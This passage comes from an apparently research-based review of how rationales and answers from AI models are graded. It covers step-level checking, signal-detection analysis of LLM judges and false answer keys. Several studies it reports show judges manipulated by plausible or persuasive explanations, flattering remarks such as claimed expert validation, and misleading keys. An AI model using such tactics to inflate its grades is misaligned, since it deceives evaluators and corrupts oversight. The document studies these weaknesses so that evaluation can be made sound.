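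*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, also counts a step as incorrect if it depends on an earlier error. This makes it natural to stop grading at the first error, since any step that depends on it is suspect too.

The result also depends on what counts as a step. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) includes a prompt for rewriting a solution so that each step contains one calculation, one factual claim or one deduction, and any skipped steps are filled in. Rewriting makes errors easier to locate, but the original solution may get credit for an inference that the rewriting model added.

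If graders only look for false steps, a rationale can score well by saying very little. For example, "The ratio is 3/2 because the trains' speeds are in the ratio 3 to 2" contains no false step but explains little. *C2-Faith* (2026) therefore tests whether model graders can find an error planted at a known step and whether they notice when steps have been deleted. Which graders did best depended on the task, so a tester who needs a grader to do both has to check both.

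### Using a model as the grader

A language model can apply most of these methods, and its instructions largely determine what it rewards. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) includes a strict prompt for checking olympiad-level solutions. The model must reject a correct answer if the reasoning behind it relies on a guess, has a gap or is faulty. When it finds an error that breaks the argument, it must skip later steps that depend on that error but still check any independent parts.

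When the instructions are looser, surface features can affect the score more. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) describes a model grading how well other models had interpreted what people said. The grader gave top marks to some interpretations that closely followed the original wording but, according to human raters, said little about its meaning. It also marked down inferences that people considered accurate, because the original had not stated them. Such a grader would score the vacuous rationale about the stick higher than the sound one.

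*Acorn* (2024), which introduced a dataset of 3,500 explanations with separate ratings for different aspects of quality, found that larger models' ratings fell within the normal range of disagreement among people. But the models followed the majority view more closely on some aspects than on others. A tester should therefore measure a grader's sensitivity and specificity for soundness directly, and not infer them from its agreement with people about another aspect, such as grammar.

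### Checking a proof by machine

Once someone has translated a rationale into a formal language, a proof checker tests whether the conclusion follows, but not whether the premises are true. Consider the wrong rationale about the stick. Let H mean that the adult holds a stick, B that both hands are in use, W that the adult is walking away and E that the adult is empty-handed. The rationale becomes

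H, H → B, B → ¬W

and from these it follows that ¬W, and therefore ¬(W ∧ E), which is the contradiction that the question asks about. A checker that receives H → B and B → ¬W as premises will accept this proof, although both are false.

### The same three rationales under different methods

The three rationales about the stick get quite different verdicts depending on the method. The checklist here has one point, that holding a stick takes up a hand.

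| Method | Sound | Vacuous | Fluent but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Usefulness to someone who was right before and after | Unsure | Unsure | Unsure |
| One-point checklist | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| First false step | None | None | Step 1 |
| Machine-checked proof | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The proof checker accepts the sound rationale once someone adds the premise that a person with something in their hand is not empty-handed. It also accepts the vacuous one, because "an adult who holds a stick is not empty-handed" already states the inference the rationale should explain.

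The checklist separates the sound rationale from the vacuous one, but a lenient grader might also give the checklist point to the wrong one, since using both hands involves using a hand. Looking for the first false step rules out the wrong rationale but not the vacuous one. Requiring both the checklist point and the absence of false steps would pass only the sound rationale, provided the grader notices that holding a stick doesn't take both hands.

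## Whether graders reward fluent explanation over sound reasoning

Word overlap favours the wrong rationale about the stick because it is only a count of shared words. People and language models read a rationale before grading it, so one might expect them to do better, as Premise 5 requires. One way to test this is to attach a convincing explanation to a wrong answer. A wrong answer has no sound rationale, so a grader who becomes more willing to accept it has missed a fault in the explanation.

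### An experiment that varies only the explanation

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, with a test called JUPE. Its main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that models tend to misread. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Then 14 models, including GPT-5.4 mini, judged the answers. They saw the image, the question and the answer, but no answer key, and rated each answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The researchers counted the first two ratings as rejections.

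The image, question and answer stayed the same while the explanation changed. A judge saw either no explanation or one of these:

- a plain justification of 80–100 words
- the chain of thought that GPT-5.4 mini wrote along with its answer
- a persuasive rewrite using one of 41 techniques, such as compliments, threats or expert endorsement
- a vacuous text, which refers to "key visual elements" without naming any
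- a mismatched text, taken from another question in the same domain.

One question asks which country on a chart ends with the second lowest GDP per person. The plain explanation is that Pakistan's line finishes lowest, with Ethiopia's just above it. This would sound reasonable whatever the chart showed, so a judge has to check it against the chart.

The average results for the 14 judges were as follows:

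| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Persuasive | 29.9 | 12.6 |
| Vacuous | 45.5 | 25.1 |
| Mismatched | 74.5 | 54.0 |

Plain explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, about as much as deliberate persuasion (12.5). Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted that answer 36–39% of the time when given a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when given a vacuous one.

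These judges answered only 52% of the questions correctly on their own, and a judge that is unsure has good reason to consider an explanation. But Cai and colleagues also paired deliberately wrong answers with 70 easier questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time. Persuasive explanations still lowered how often the judges rejected these wrong answers, from 84% to 77%.

None of the judges is among the leading models at the end of 2026, and the researchers ran the commercial ones at their lowest reasoning setting. More reasoning might help, though perhaps not much. On a scale from 0 to 100, plain explanations raised six open-weight judges' ratings of wrong answers by 14.1 points. When these judges reasoned before judging, the increase was 11.5 points. The increase was 22.7 points when the explanation and answer formed a single response, as they usually do in a chatbot's reply.

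### Separating leniency from judgement

A judge might reject fewer wrong answers because it has become worse at recognising them or more lenient towards all answers. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, distinguishes between these two causes.

Suppose each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence in its favour. Right answers give more on average, but the amounts vary, so there are two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. The judge accepts an answer if the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion, c. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is the judge's discriminability, d′. If the judge rejects a share W of the wrong answers and a share R of the right ones, then

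d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0. The criterion is measured from the midpoint between the curves, and a lower value means a more lenient judge. Many researchers call d′ "sensitivity", but it differs from the share of faulty rationales that a grader flags. That share changes whenever the criterion does.

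Without explanations, the average rejection rates for wrong and right answers give z(0.424) = −0.192 and z(0.233) = −0.729, so d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46. With plain explanations, z(0.297) = −0.533 and z(0.126) = −1.146, so d′ is 0.61 and c is −0.84. The criterion moved by −0.38, while discriminability barely changed. If only the criterion had moved, the judges would have rejected 28.4% of the wrong answers and 13.4% of the right ones, close to the actual 29.7% and 12.6%.

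Cai and colleagues calculated the criterion and d′ separately for each judge, then averaged the results. The criterion fell by 0.39 and d′ rose by 0.04 (95% confidence interval for d′: −0.16 to +0.26). The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the judges became more lenient, but it can't rule out a modest change in how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found clearly unequal widths when three small models answered factual questions. If the same is true of these judges, a change in the criterion alone would alter the calculated d′, so the small increase is not evidence of better judgement.

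### Why overall accuracy hides the change

The judges' overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, depending on the kind of plausible explanation. With plain explanations, an average judge correctly rejected about 12 fewer of the 96 wrong answers but correctly accepted about 9 more of the 84 right ones, so the changes nearly cancelled out. If 90% of the answers had been right, the same rejection rates would have raised accuracy from 73% to 82%, even though the judges were missing more errors.

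The effect on estimates of a model's performance is larger. GPT-5.4 mini answered 47% of the questions correctly. The judges' average rates imply that they accepted about 67% of its answers when the answers had no explanation and 78% when they had a plain one. A model that explains its answers could therefore appear better than an equally accurate model that doesn't.

Acceptance also became slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right. Without explanations, the judges were 1.33 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one (76.7% against 57.6%). With plain explanations, they were 1.24 times as likely (87.4% against 70.3%).

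### Whether the judges were rewarding fluency

The vacuous texts are fluent, at least in the sense that a language model can easily predict their wording, but they made the judges slightly stricter. The mismatched texts made the judges much stricter. The judges therefore seem to have responded to specific support for the answer, whether or not it was true, and weren't simply rewarding the presence of an explanation.

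The amount of rhetoric in an explanation made no measurable difference to how often wrong answers were rejected. Three models rated the persuasive rhetoric in each explanation, and across the 41 techniques these ratings did not correlate with the fall in rejections. Threats had the highest rating and a technique that packs in information had the lowest, but in one version of the test they lowered the rejection of wrong answers by similar amounts, 15.2 and 14.4 points. This suggests that the apparent reasons for the answer accounted for most of the effect, though wording may still matter, since all the persuasive texts started from the same chain of thought.

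Coherence may matter more than polish. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, at the start of a model's reasoning. GPT-4o then accepted 18.4% of the answers instead of 48.6%, although the answers had not changed. The truth of the inserted sentences had little consistent effect, and GPT-4o accepted 23.4% of the answers when all four were false.

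These experiments measure verdicts on answers, but *C2-Faith* has some evidence about individual steps. The planted errors that OpenAI's o4-mini missed were more often in steps with procedural phrases such as "let", "cancel" or "just need", while those it caught were more often in steps with concrete mathematical content, such as fractions, roots and sums. A step that sounds like ordinary procedure may be easier to accept without checking.

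### Judges that resisted, and judges that became stricter

Two of the judges in JUPE did not become more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with a plain one. Its criterion moved by almost the same small amount with a vacuous text as with a plain explanation, so the support offered for an answer seems to have made little difference. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers (38.5%, up from 28.1%) and fewer right ones (16.7%, down from 22.6%). But on a separate set of questions about everyday scenes, it rejected fewer wrong answers with plain explanations (70.8%, down from 75.0%).

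The ability to answer the questions does not explain which judges resisted becoming more lenient. Gemini 3 Flash answered 73.9% of the main questions correctly, more than any other judge, and still became more lenient. Luna answered only 47.2% correctly.

Cai and colleagues also tried adding a single sentence to the instructions of ten judges. Without it, the judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers that had no explanation and 24.4% of those with a persuasive one. Warning them that the explanation might bias them raised the second figure to 25.3%, telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%, and telling them to be conservative raised it to 30.4%. The conservative instruction also made them reject more right answers, 14.3% instead of 11.3%. It moved the criterion about a third of the way back to its level without explanations and left discriminability nearly unchanged.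 Its effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B to a loss of one point for InternVL3.5 8B.

Tu and colleagues argue that strong judges can partly use reasoning as evidence. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Seeing the reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 accept fewer of these answers, and its agreement with the answer key rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But the published figures imply that it rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%, and that its d′, a measure of how well it told right answers from wrong ones, fell from 1.88 to 1.59. Its agreement rose because it became stricter on a set where most answers were wrong, so the rise is poor evidence that it was using the reasoning well.

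*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also found that judges became stricter. Five models used customer reviews to check restaurant recommendations against requirements such as price and good service. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of the checks the recommending model had supposedly made. The judges caught almost every wrong recommendation, with or without this account. But as the account became more detailed, the most susceptible judge went from rejecting 58% of the right recommendations to rejecting 96%, while two Claude models barely changed.

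In this experiment, the reviews always contained the evidence against a wrong recommendation, and the judges had instructions to verify claims. A longer account gave them more to verify. When the reviews didn't state which restaurant they were about, the judges cited that problem in about 60% of their mistaken rejections. Labelling the reviews reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. An explanation can therefore make a judge too strict or too lenient, perhaps depending on what the judge can check.

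### Persuasive wording in graded mathematics

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested cruder forms of persuasion. They added remarks such as "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly" to mathematical solutions with deliberate errors, then had fourteen models score the solutions from 0 to 5. Among the four judges shown in detail, the largest reported increase from a single technique was 8%. In that case, a remark appealing to consistency with the judge's past assessments raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one set of competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19.

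Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but their conclusion depends on counting any increase in score as a success. The average score GPT-4o gave rose in only 14 of 42 combinations of technique and problem set, and fell in the other 28. Claiming that most people agreed with the solution lowered the average score on all six sets. The average increases they report for each technique also leave out the cases where scores fell.

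The scores without any persuasion may be more worrying. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the faulty solutions an average of 3.88 to 4.40 out of 5, depending on the problem set, and GPT-4o gave them 2.58 to 3.29. Some partial credit may be fair, since a solution with one arithmetic slip can contain a lot of correct reasoning. But these mostly orderly solutions earned far more credit on their own than any flattering remark added. This fits the finding in JUPE that ordinary explanations have about as much influence as deliberately persuasive ones.

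### Persuasiveness and logic in debates

Human readers can also prefer arguments for reasons other than their logic. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 13 students and nine model set-ups debated British policy on healthcare, immigration and welfare. More than 3,000 people compared excerpts from the 192 debates and chose the more persuasive speaker. Every model set-up ranked above all the students.

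The researchers also ranked the debaters by who won the debates under formal rules. A student came first, and five of the top ten were students. The set-up that readers found most persuasive, a version of GPT-4o with several cooperating agents and a database of arguments, came thirteenth. The two rankings put 38% of all pairs of debaters in opposite orders, compared with about half for unrelated rankings.

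The second ranking, which Robinson and colleagues call "logical", is a doubtful measure of sound argument. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing its own, and the models themselves decided whether to do so. A stubborn debater with bad arguments could therefore beat a reasonable one. Readers saw only four turns at a time, while the formal result depended on the whole debate. The study shows that readers found the models' text persuasive, but it is weaker evidence that the models argued badly.

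More direct evidence on human graders is limited. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of model-written answers tended to treat density and the number of references as signs of quality, even when the references were not credible or relevant. They sometimes gave credit for fluency, length and apparent completeness too. Experts can be harder to impress. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), experienced examiners marked models' attempts at a Polish legal qualifying exam. They called one attempt "a collection of mismatched fragments", and their marks differed substantially from those of a model grader. Neither study kept the answer fixed and varied only the explanation, so neither gives a human figure to compare with the 12.7 points in JUPE.

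Chen and colleagues note a similar pattern in earlier research on people who monitor automated systems, which found that decision aids can change how readily people raise an alarm without making them better at detecting problems. Explanations could plausibly have the same effect on human graders.

### When an explanation should change a judge's mind

One could reply that an explanation is evidence, so a judge should take it into account and can reasonably become more willing to accept an answer after reading a good case for it. For example, someone who has trouble reading a crowded chart may see which line ends second from the bottom after reading an explanation of where to look.

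How much a convincing explanation should raise a judge's confidence in an answer depends on how easily someone could make an equally good case for a wrong one. Suppose a judge thinks an answer has an even chance of being right. If 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones come with a convincing explanation, seeing one should raise the probability to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. If 90% of wrong answers come with one too, the probability should rise only to 51%. In JUPE, a model was instructed to write an explanation supporting every answer, right or wrong. A convincing explanation was therefore almost no evidence that an answer was right, and a judge should have relied only on claims it could check against the image.

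Explanations that help a judge see what is in the image should improve discriminability, so that the judge accepts more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. Luna's results on the main set fit this pattern, but the average results don't. A more lenient criterion can be an improvement if a judge was too strict to begin with, but these judges were already accepting more than half of the wrong answers.

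Another test would use pairs of equally fluent explanations that differ in one claim that can be checked against the image. For example, Ethiopia's line might end below Vietnam's in one explanation and above it in the other. A judge that uses explanations properly should trust the false version less. The mismatched texts in JUPE are a much easier version of this test because they are about a different question.

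Cai and colleagues did find one clear case of improper influence. For questions about everyday scenes, they drew a red box around the object the answer named, even when the answer was wrong. The box shows where the object is but gives no reason to think it is the right one. Adding the box to a plain explanation lowered the share of wrong answers that graders rejected from 57.5% to 50.3%.

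## Right answers with faulty reasons, and what a rationale grade adds

A tester with a reliable answer key can reject wrong answers without grading rationales. A rationale grade can add the most when the answer is right but the reason is faulty, because a score based on answers alone gives full credit in that case. How much it adds depends on how often this happens and whether graders notice the fault.

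### Right answers to hard physics questions

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* measured both, using the 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved in numbered steps. The researchers had left out multiple-choice questions, to make lucky guesses less likely, and questions that needed only recall.

Each of the 237 solutions received one label for whether its final answer was right and another for the first step, if any, that stated something false. A false statement counted even if the model later corrected it or never used it. Dropping an approach or leaving out a proof did not count as an error. A solution without a false step is "clean" in this sense, but not necessarily sound.

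Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 challenged those labels and then produced its own, and Claude gave a final verdict. The lead author settled disagreements between the physicists and the models without seeing which side had proposed which label. The two sides agreed on whether the final answer was right for 95.6% of the solutions they had both labelled, and on whether there was an error for 79.3%. When both named a false step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. GPT-5.5 had itself written a third of the solutions it helped to label.

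In the final labels, all 83 solutions with a wrong answer contained an error, as did 24 (15.6%) of the 154 with the right answer. The labels for these 24 are the least certain in the data, since the lead author had to settle 16 of them. The researchers also had the reference answers while labelling, which may have led them to miss subtle errors in solutions with the right answer.

### Errors that the answer did not depend on

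Only two of the 24 solutions had an error on which the support for the answer depended. In eight, the model made a false statement while exploring an idea or corrected it before the end. In one of these, it gave the wrong rank for a matrix and calculated the right one several steps later. In another seven, the error was in a side remark. For example, when asked for the amplitude of a wave after it had passed through a slab, the model answered correctly but misdescribed the wave's phase. The last seven had a wrong number or formula that didn't affect the result, as when the same wrong factor appeared in two parts of a calculation and cancelled out.

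One of the two errors that the model's answers depended on was about a violin with a mute on its bridge. The question asked in part whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but the reason is that the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many of a set of values lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that the values above zero come in identical pairs, so it counted the value zero and one such pair. The two values in that pair are actually different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

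Two solutions out of 154 is 1.3%. With so few cases, the true rate for questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 4.6%.

Whether the other 22 errors matter depends on the purpose of the grade. Every false step matters to an engineer who is going to reuse an intermediate formula. But a tester who wants to know whether the model could infer the answer has little reason to deny credit for a correct amplitude because of a wrong remark about the wave's phase.

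Errors that don't affect the answer are common in longer reasoning too. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which earlier statements each step relied on, and found that 79.6% of errors did not connect to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0% did connect to the final answer, but the answer was still right.

### What the answer key does for graders

Eight models, from the small Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, then graded the physics solutions. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded its own solutions as well as those of the other two models. The researchers scored the graders by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 50%. The graders averaged 63.7% without the reference answer, 71.2% with a reference answer that the instructions described as unverified, and 79.6% with one described as known to be correct.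 The instructions also warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

The gain came from the solutions with wrong answers, where the key raised sensitivity by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 right answers with an error, sensitivity changed by −8.3 points (95% confidence interval: −19.6 to +3.0), so there is no evidence that the key helped. This makes sense because a grader can see that an answer differs from the key without reading the reasoning. A program that only compared answers would flag 83 of the 107 faulty solutions, miss the 24 with right answers, and pass all 130 clean ones. Its balanced accuracy would still be 88.8%, higher than the average grader's with the key.

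The key helped graders less in finding the error. They named the right step in 26.1% of the faulty solutions without the key and 37.9% with it.

Among the 154 solutions with right answers, balanced accuracy was 58.6% without the key and 59.7% with it. The key mostly made graders more lenient towards these solutions, much as explanations did in JUPE. Graders passed more of the clean solutions, but also more of the 24 with errors. In another version of the test, graders gave a verdict, then saw the key and could change their verdict. They then flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had passed, but only 18.0% of the right-answer solutions whose errors they had missed.

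### False keys

To test how much graders relied on the answer key, the researchers gave seven of them false keys for the same solutions. For 82 solutions with a wrong answer, the false key matched that answer. The graders flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than with the true key, and 38.9 points less often than with no key.

The false key even made graders overlook errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a grader without a key had identified the exact step that was wrong. Graders passed the solution in only 2 of these cases when given the true key, but in 98 when given the matching false key. Even Fable 5, a strong grader, flagged 83.3% of these solutions without a key and 19.2% with the false one.

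For 50 clean solutions, the researchers used as the answer key a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. This raised the share of solutions that graders flagged by 58.0 points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the grader blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, even though every step was labeled as fine. A grader can therefore produce a detailed criticism just because a solution's answer doesn't match the key.

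A grader can reasonably use a key that it has good reason to trust, since a right answer makes sound reasoning more likely. But when the grader does this, a tester who counts both the answer and the grade as evidence partly counts the same fact twice. To learn whether the argument holds up, the tester needs answer-blind grading, in which the grader doesn't see the key.

False keys also occur in practice. Of the 99 exam questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They corrected the keys for 14 of the 79 questions they kept. If they had left those keys uncorrected, graders would have flagged about 10 percentage points more of the clean solutions (14/79 × 58), assuming that every one of those keys conflicted with the right answer and that the effect was as large as in the experiment.

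### Why the reported rates differ

Other studies give figures that look much higher than 15.6%. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) studied questions that come with supporting passages. Human annotators checked whether each step in 437 solutions was grounded in the passages. Of the solutions with at least one ungrounded step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

The one-half figure is the share of faulty solutions that reach the right answer, not the share of right answers that have faulty solutions. In the physics study, the same share is 24 out of 107, or 22%. Pham and colleagues also chose solutions on which three model judges had disagreed, so their sample is not typical.

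An ungrounded step is not always false, either. In one case, the model was asked for the main international airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. It wrote that the team's home, Bromma, is a district of Stockholm, which is true but not stated in the passages. The physics study would not have counted this as an error. In another case, the model first wrote that a man had committed fraud by selling a defective bicycle, then corrected itself because he had not known about the defect. Both studies would still count the first statement as a fault.

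Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, reports that 50–69% of right answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had flawed reasoning. Three language models scored each step as 1, 0.5 or 0, and a solution counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. A two-step solution with one slightly flawed step averages 0.75 and fails, while a ten-step solution with one completely wrong step averages 0.9 and passes. The measure therefore depends a good deal on the number of steps, and it doesn't identify errors in the steps that the answer depends on.

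The rate can depend heavily on what counts as an error. In the physics study, the same solutions give a rate of 15.6% when any false statement counts and 1.3% when only errors that the answer depends on count.

Stronger models also make fewer errors. In *GRACE*, 43.7% of the steps by open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were ungrounded, against 23.8% for those with 27 to 35 billion. But rewarding a model only for right answers can make its reasoning worse. When Pham and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way, its answers improved, but the share of grounded steps fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. Rewarding grounded steps as well raised that share to 74.6% and improved the answers further.

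How often a right answer rests on faulty reasoning depends partly on how easy the question is to guess. On multiple-choice physics questions, the small model Qwen 3 1.7B had flawed reasoning behind more than half of its right answers. The share was far lower for the leading models on physics questions without options.

How easily an error spreads also matters. In a chain of arithmetic, a wrong number usually makes the answer wrong. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, changed one intermediate number in a small model's reasoning about school maths problems. The model still reached the right answer 19% of the time after an early change and 35% after a late one. A right answer is therefore better evidence of correct steps in such a problem than in a question where several independent facts support the same option.

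### Reasons that leave things out

Tests with images have many of the same problems. *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) introduced CRYSTAL, a set of 6,372 questions about pictures, each with a list of reference steps. One question asked which of three Xbox consoles is the smallest. A model correctly chose the middle one but wrote that it was larger than the others.

A program matches the model's steps with reference steps that are close enough in meaning, then calculates precision, recall and F1 from the matches. Among 20 models, GPT-5 gave the most right answers (58.0%) but had an F1 of only 0.612. GPT-5-mini gave slightly fewer (55.6%) but had the highest F1, 0.773.

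Barrios and Jin see this as evidence that a right answer does not guarantee good reasoning. They point out that 36.4% of the questions are multiple-choice or have only two possible answers, so models can sometimes choose correctly without complete reasoning. But GPT-5's low score comes almost entirely from missing steps. Nearly all the steps it wrote matched the reference (precision 0.925), but it covered fewer than half of the reference steps (recall 0.479) because it wrote about 5 steps per question, while the references averaged nearly 12.

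The instructions may explain much of this difference. The prompt shown for writing reference steps gives 15–20 items as typical, while the models being tested are told to give enough steps to make the answer evident "without filler". The reference for whether a Z key is visible in a keyboard photo includes steps about the 9 and 6 keys, which a model can leave out without reasoning badly.

The matching is also lenient. In a sample of 100 pairs of steps, the program counted 53 as matches, and a human annotator rejected 16 of those. The sample deliberately included many difficult pairs, so the usual error rate is probably lower. CRYSTAL mainly measures how much of a reference explanation a model covers, and it doesn't measure how many right answers have unsound reasons.

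By contrast, graders that read a solution without a reference rarely object to omissions. Madiraju removed a required step from worked solutions to school maths problems and asked four open-weight models whether the answer followed. The models passed 78–99% of these solutions. The smallest model caught the most omissions, at 22%, and the largest, with 26 billion parameters, caught 4.7%. The largest model flagged 29.3% of solutions that contained an invented fact and 2.0% of intact solutions.

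Passing a solution with a missing step is often reasonable. If a solution to the train problem omits the line that turns (27x + 17y)/(x + y) = 23 into 4x = 6y, the answer still follows, and a reader can fill in the algebra. Madiraju accepts this and treats the result as a measure of insensitivity to omissions. But a tester who wants to know whether the model could supply the step still has a problem, because a model that skips the hard part of a derivation will usually pass.

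### Support for an answer and support for its rationale

A single verdict can also confuse whether the evidence supports the answer with whether the rationale describes that evidence correctly. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) separated the two using 400 questions that require combining facts from several passages. For each question, they kept the passages and the proposed answer the same and changed the rationale. Some rationales were only reworded, while others contained a factual error, such as a wrong name or date, or pointed to a different answer.

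The grader was a DeepSeek model instructed to check the rationale and judge whether the output was supported. Rewording altered its verdict in 1–4% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the factual changes altered it in 34–55%. Without the instruction to check the rationale, the factual changes altered the verdict in only 10–22%.

For 100 of the questions, Zhang and Wu then asked for separate verdicts on the answer, the rationale and the output as a whole:

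| Rationale | Answer supported (%) | Rationale consistent with the passages (%) | Whole output supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original or reworded | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong name, date or other fact | 90 | 12 | 12 |
| Points to a different answer | 84 | 11 | 9 |

The grader could mostly tell that an answer was right even when the rationale was bad, but when it gave a single verdict, it was unclear whether it was judging the answer or the rationale. In an audit of 42 altered rationales that people confirmed to be faulty, the grader's original single verdicts rejected a correct answer because of its rationale in 13 cases and accepted the output despite the faulty rationale in 16 others. Asking for separate verdicts on the answer and the rationale takes little extra effort and reveals both kinds of error.

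Most of these faults were artificial, but Zhang and Wu also checked 100 unaltered rationales and found that 11 misrepresented the evidence. The 100 included rationales for wrong answers as well as right ones.

### How much a grade adds to a right answer

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should raise a tester's confidence. Let π be the share of right answers whose reasoning is clean. After a pass, the probability that the reasoning is clean is

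π × specificity / [π × specificity + (1 − π) × (1 − sensitivity)]

In the physics study, 130 of the 154 right answers had clean reasoning, so π is 84.4%. Without a key, the graders' average specificity was 0.655. Their balanced accuracy on right answers was 0.586, which implies a sensitivity of 2 × 0.586 − 0.655, or about 0.52. A grader with these rates would pass about 85 of the 130 clean solutions and between 11 and 12 of the 24 faulty ones. A pass therefore raises the probability of clean reasoning from 84% to 88%. The grader would flag about 45 clean solutions and 12 faulty ones, so about 22% of its flags would be correct.

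A right answer is much stronger evidence that a solution is clean than a passing grade is. Of all 237 solutions, 55% were clean. The share rises to 84% among solutions with the right answer, but only to 68% among those an average grader passed, whether or not the answer was right.

Requiring both a right answer and a passing grade on the rationale can make a model's score less accurate. The three models gave the right answer 65% of the time, and gave it with clean reasoning 55% of the time. Counting only right answers whose rationales pass would give 41%, which is further from the true 55% than 65% is. A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct for this on average, but not for individual solutions.

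The next table repeats the calculation under other assumptions.

| Case | Probability of no relevant fault before grading (%) | After a pass (%) | Probability that a flag is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grader, no key | 84 | 88 | 22 |
| Average grader, true key | 84 | 88 | 25 |
| Average grader, load-bearing errors only | 98.7 | 99.7 | 3 |
| Fable 5, no key | 84 | 89–91 | 61–70 |
| Hypothetical grader, both rates 84% | 84 | 97 | 49 |
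| Average grader, four-option questions | 73 | 78 | 36 |
| Average grader, yes-or-no questions | 57 | 65 | 53 |

Only two of the 154 solutions contained an error that the answer depended on. The graders flagged those two 87.5% of the time, but they also flagged more than a third of the other 152. If only such errors count, nearly every flag would be a false alarm. A tester would need many more than two such solutions to estimate these rates well.

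A stronger grader improves the reliability of flags more than that of passes. Fable 5 had a specificity of 0.961 and an overall sensitivity of 0.726, but the overall sensitivity includes solutions with wrong answers, where it caught errors more often. The published figures imply that it caught only a third to a half of the errors in solutions with right answers. Its flags would be worth a physicist's time because most would be correct, but its passes would be only slightly more informative than the average grader's.

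A pass is more informative when the grader misses fewer errors. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find false steps in olympiad-level mathematics, and GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100 on a combination of sensitivity and specificity. The rates for the hypothetical grader in the table are suggested by this score, but they are optimistic for whole solutions with right answers because the tests scored single steps. Combining graders may also help. A panel of three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored up to 12 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did individually.

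For the guessable questions, the table reuses the earlier example of a model that infers 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. Guesses account for 27% of its right answers on four-option questions and 43% on yes-or-no questions, so the grader has more lucky guesses to detect. With the average grader, a pass adds about 6 percentage points on four-option questions and 7 on yes-or-no questions, compared with 4 in physics.

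All these figures depend on the labels being correct and on graders doing equally well on other questions. The sensitivity of 0.52 comes from only 24 solutions and is an average over very different graders, one of which flagged 94.5% of everything it graded. Testers could get more cases by planting errors in correct solutions without changing the answer, as *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) does for questions about images. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make naturally.

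The figures for guessable questions also assume that a model which guessed always writes a faulty rationale. If it wrote a clean one half of the time, by working backwards from an answer that happened to be right, a pass on a four-option question would raise the probability that the model had inferred the answer from 73% to only 75%.
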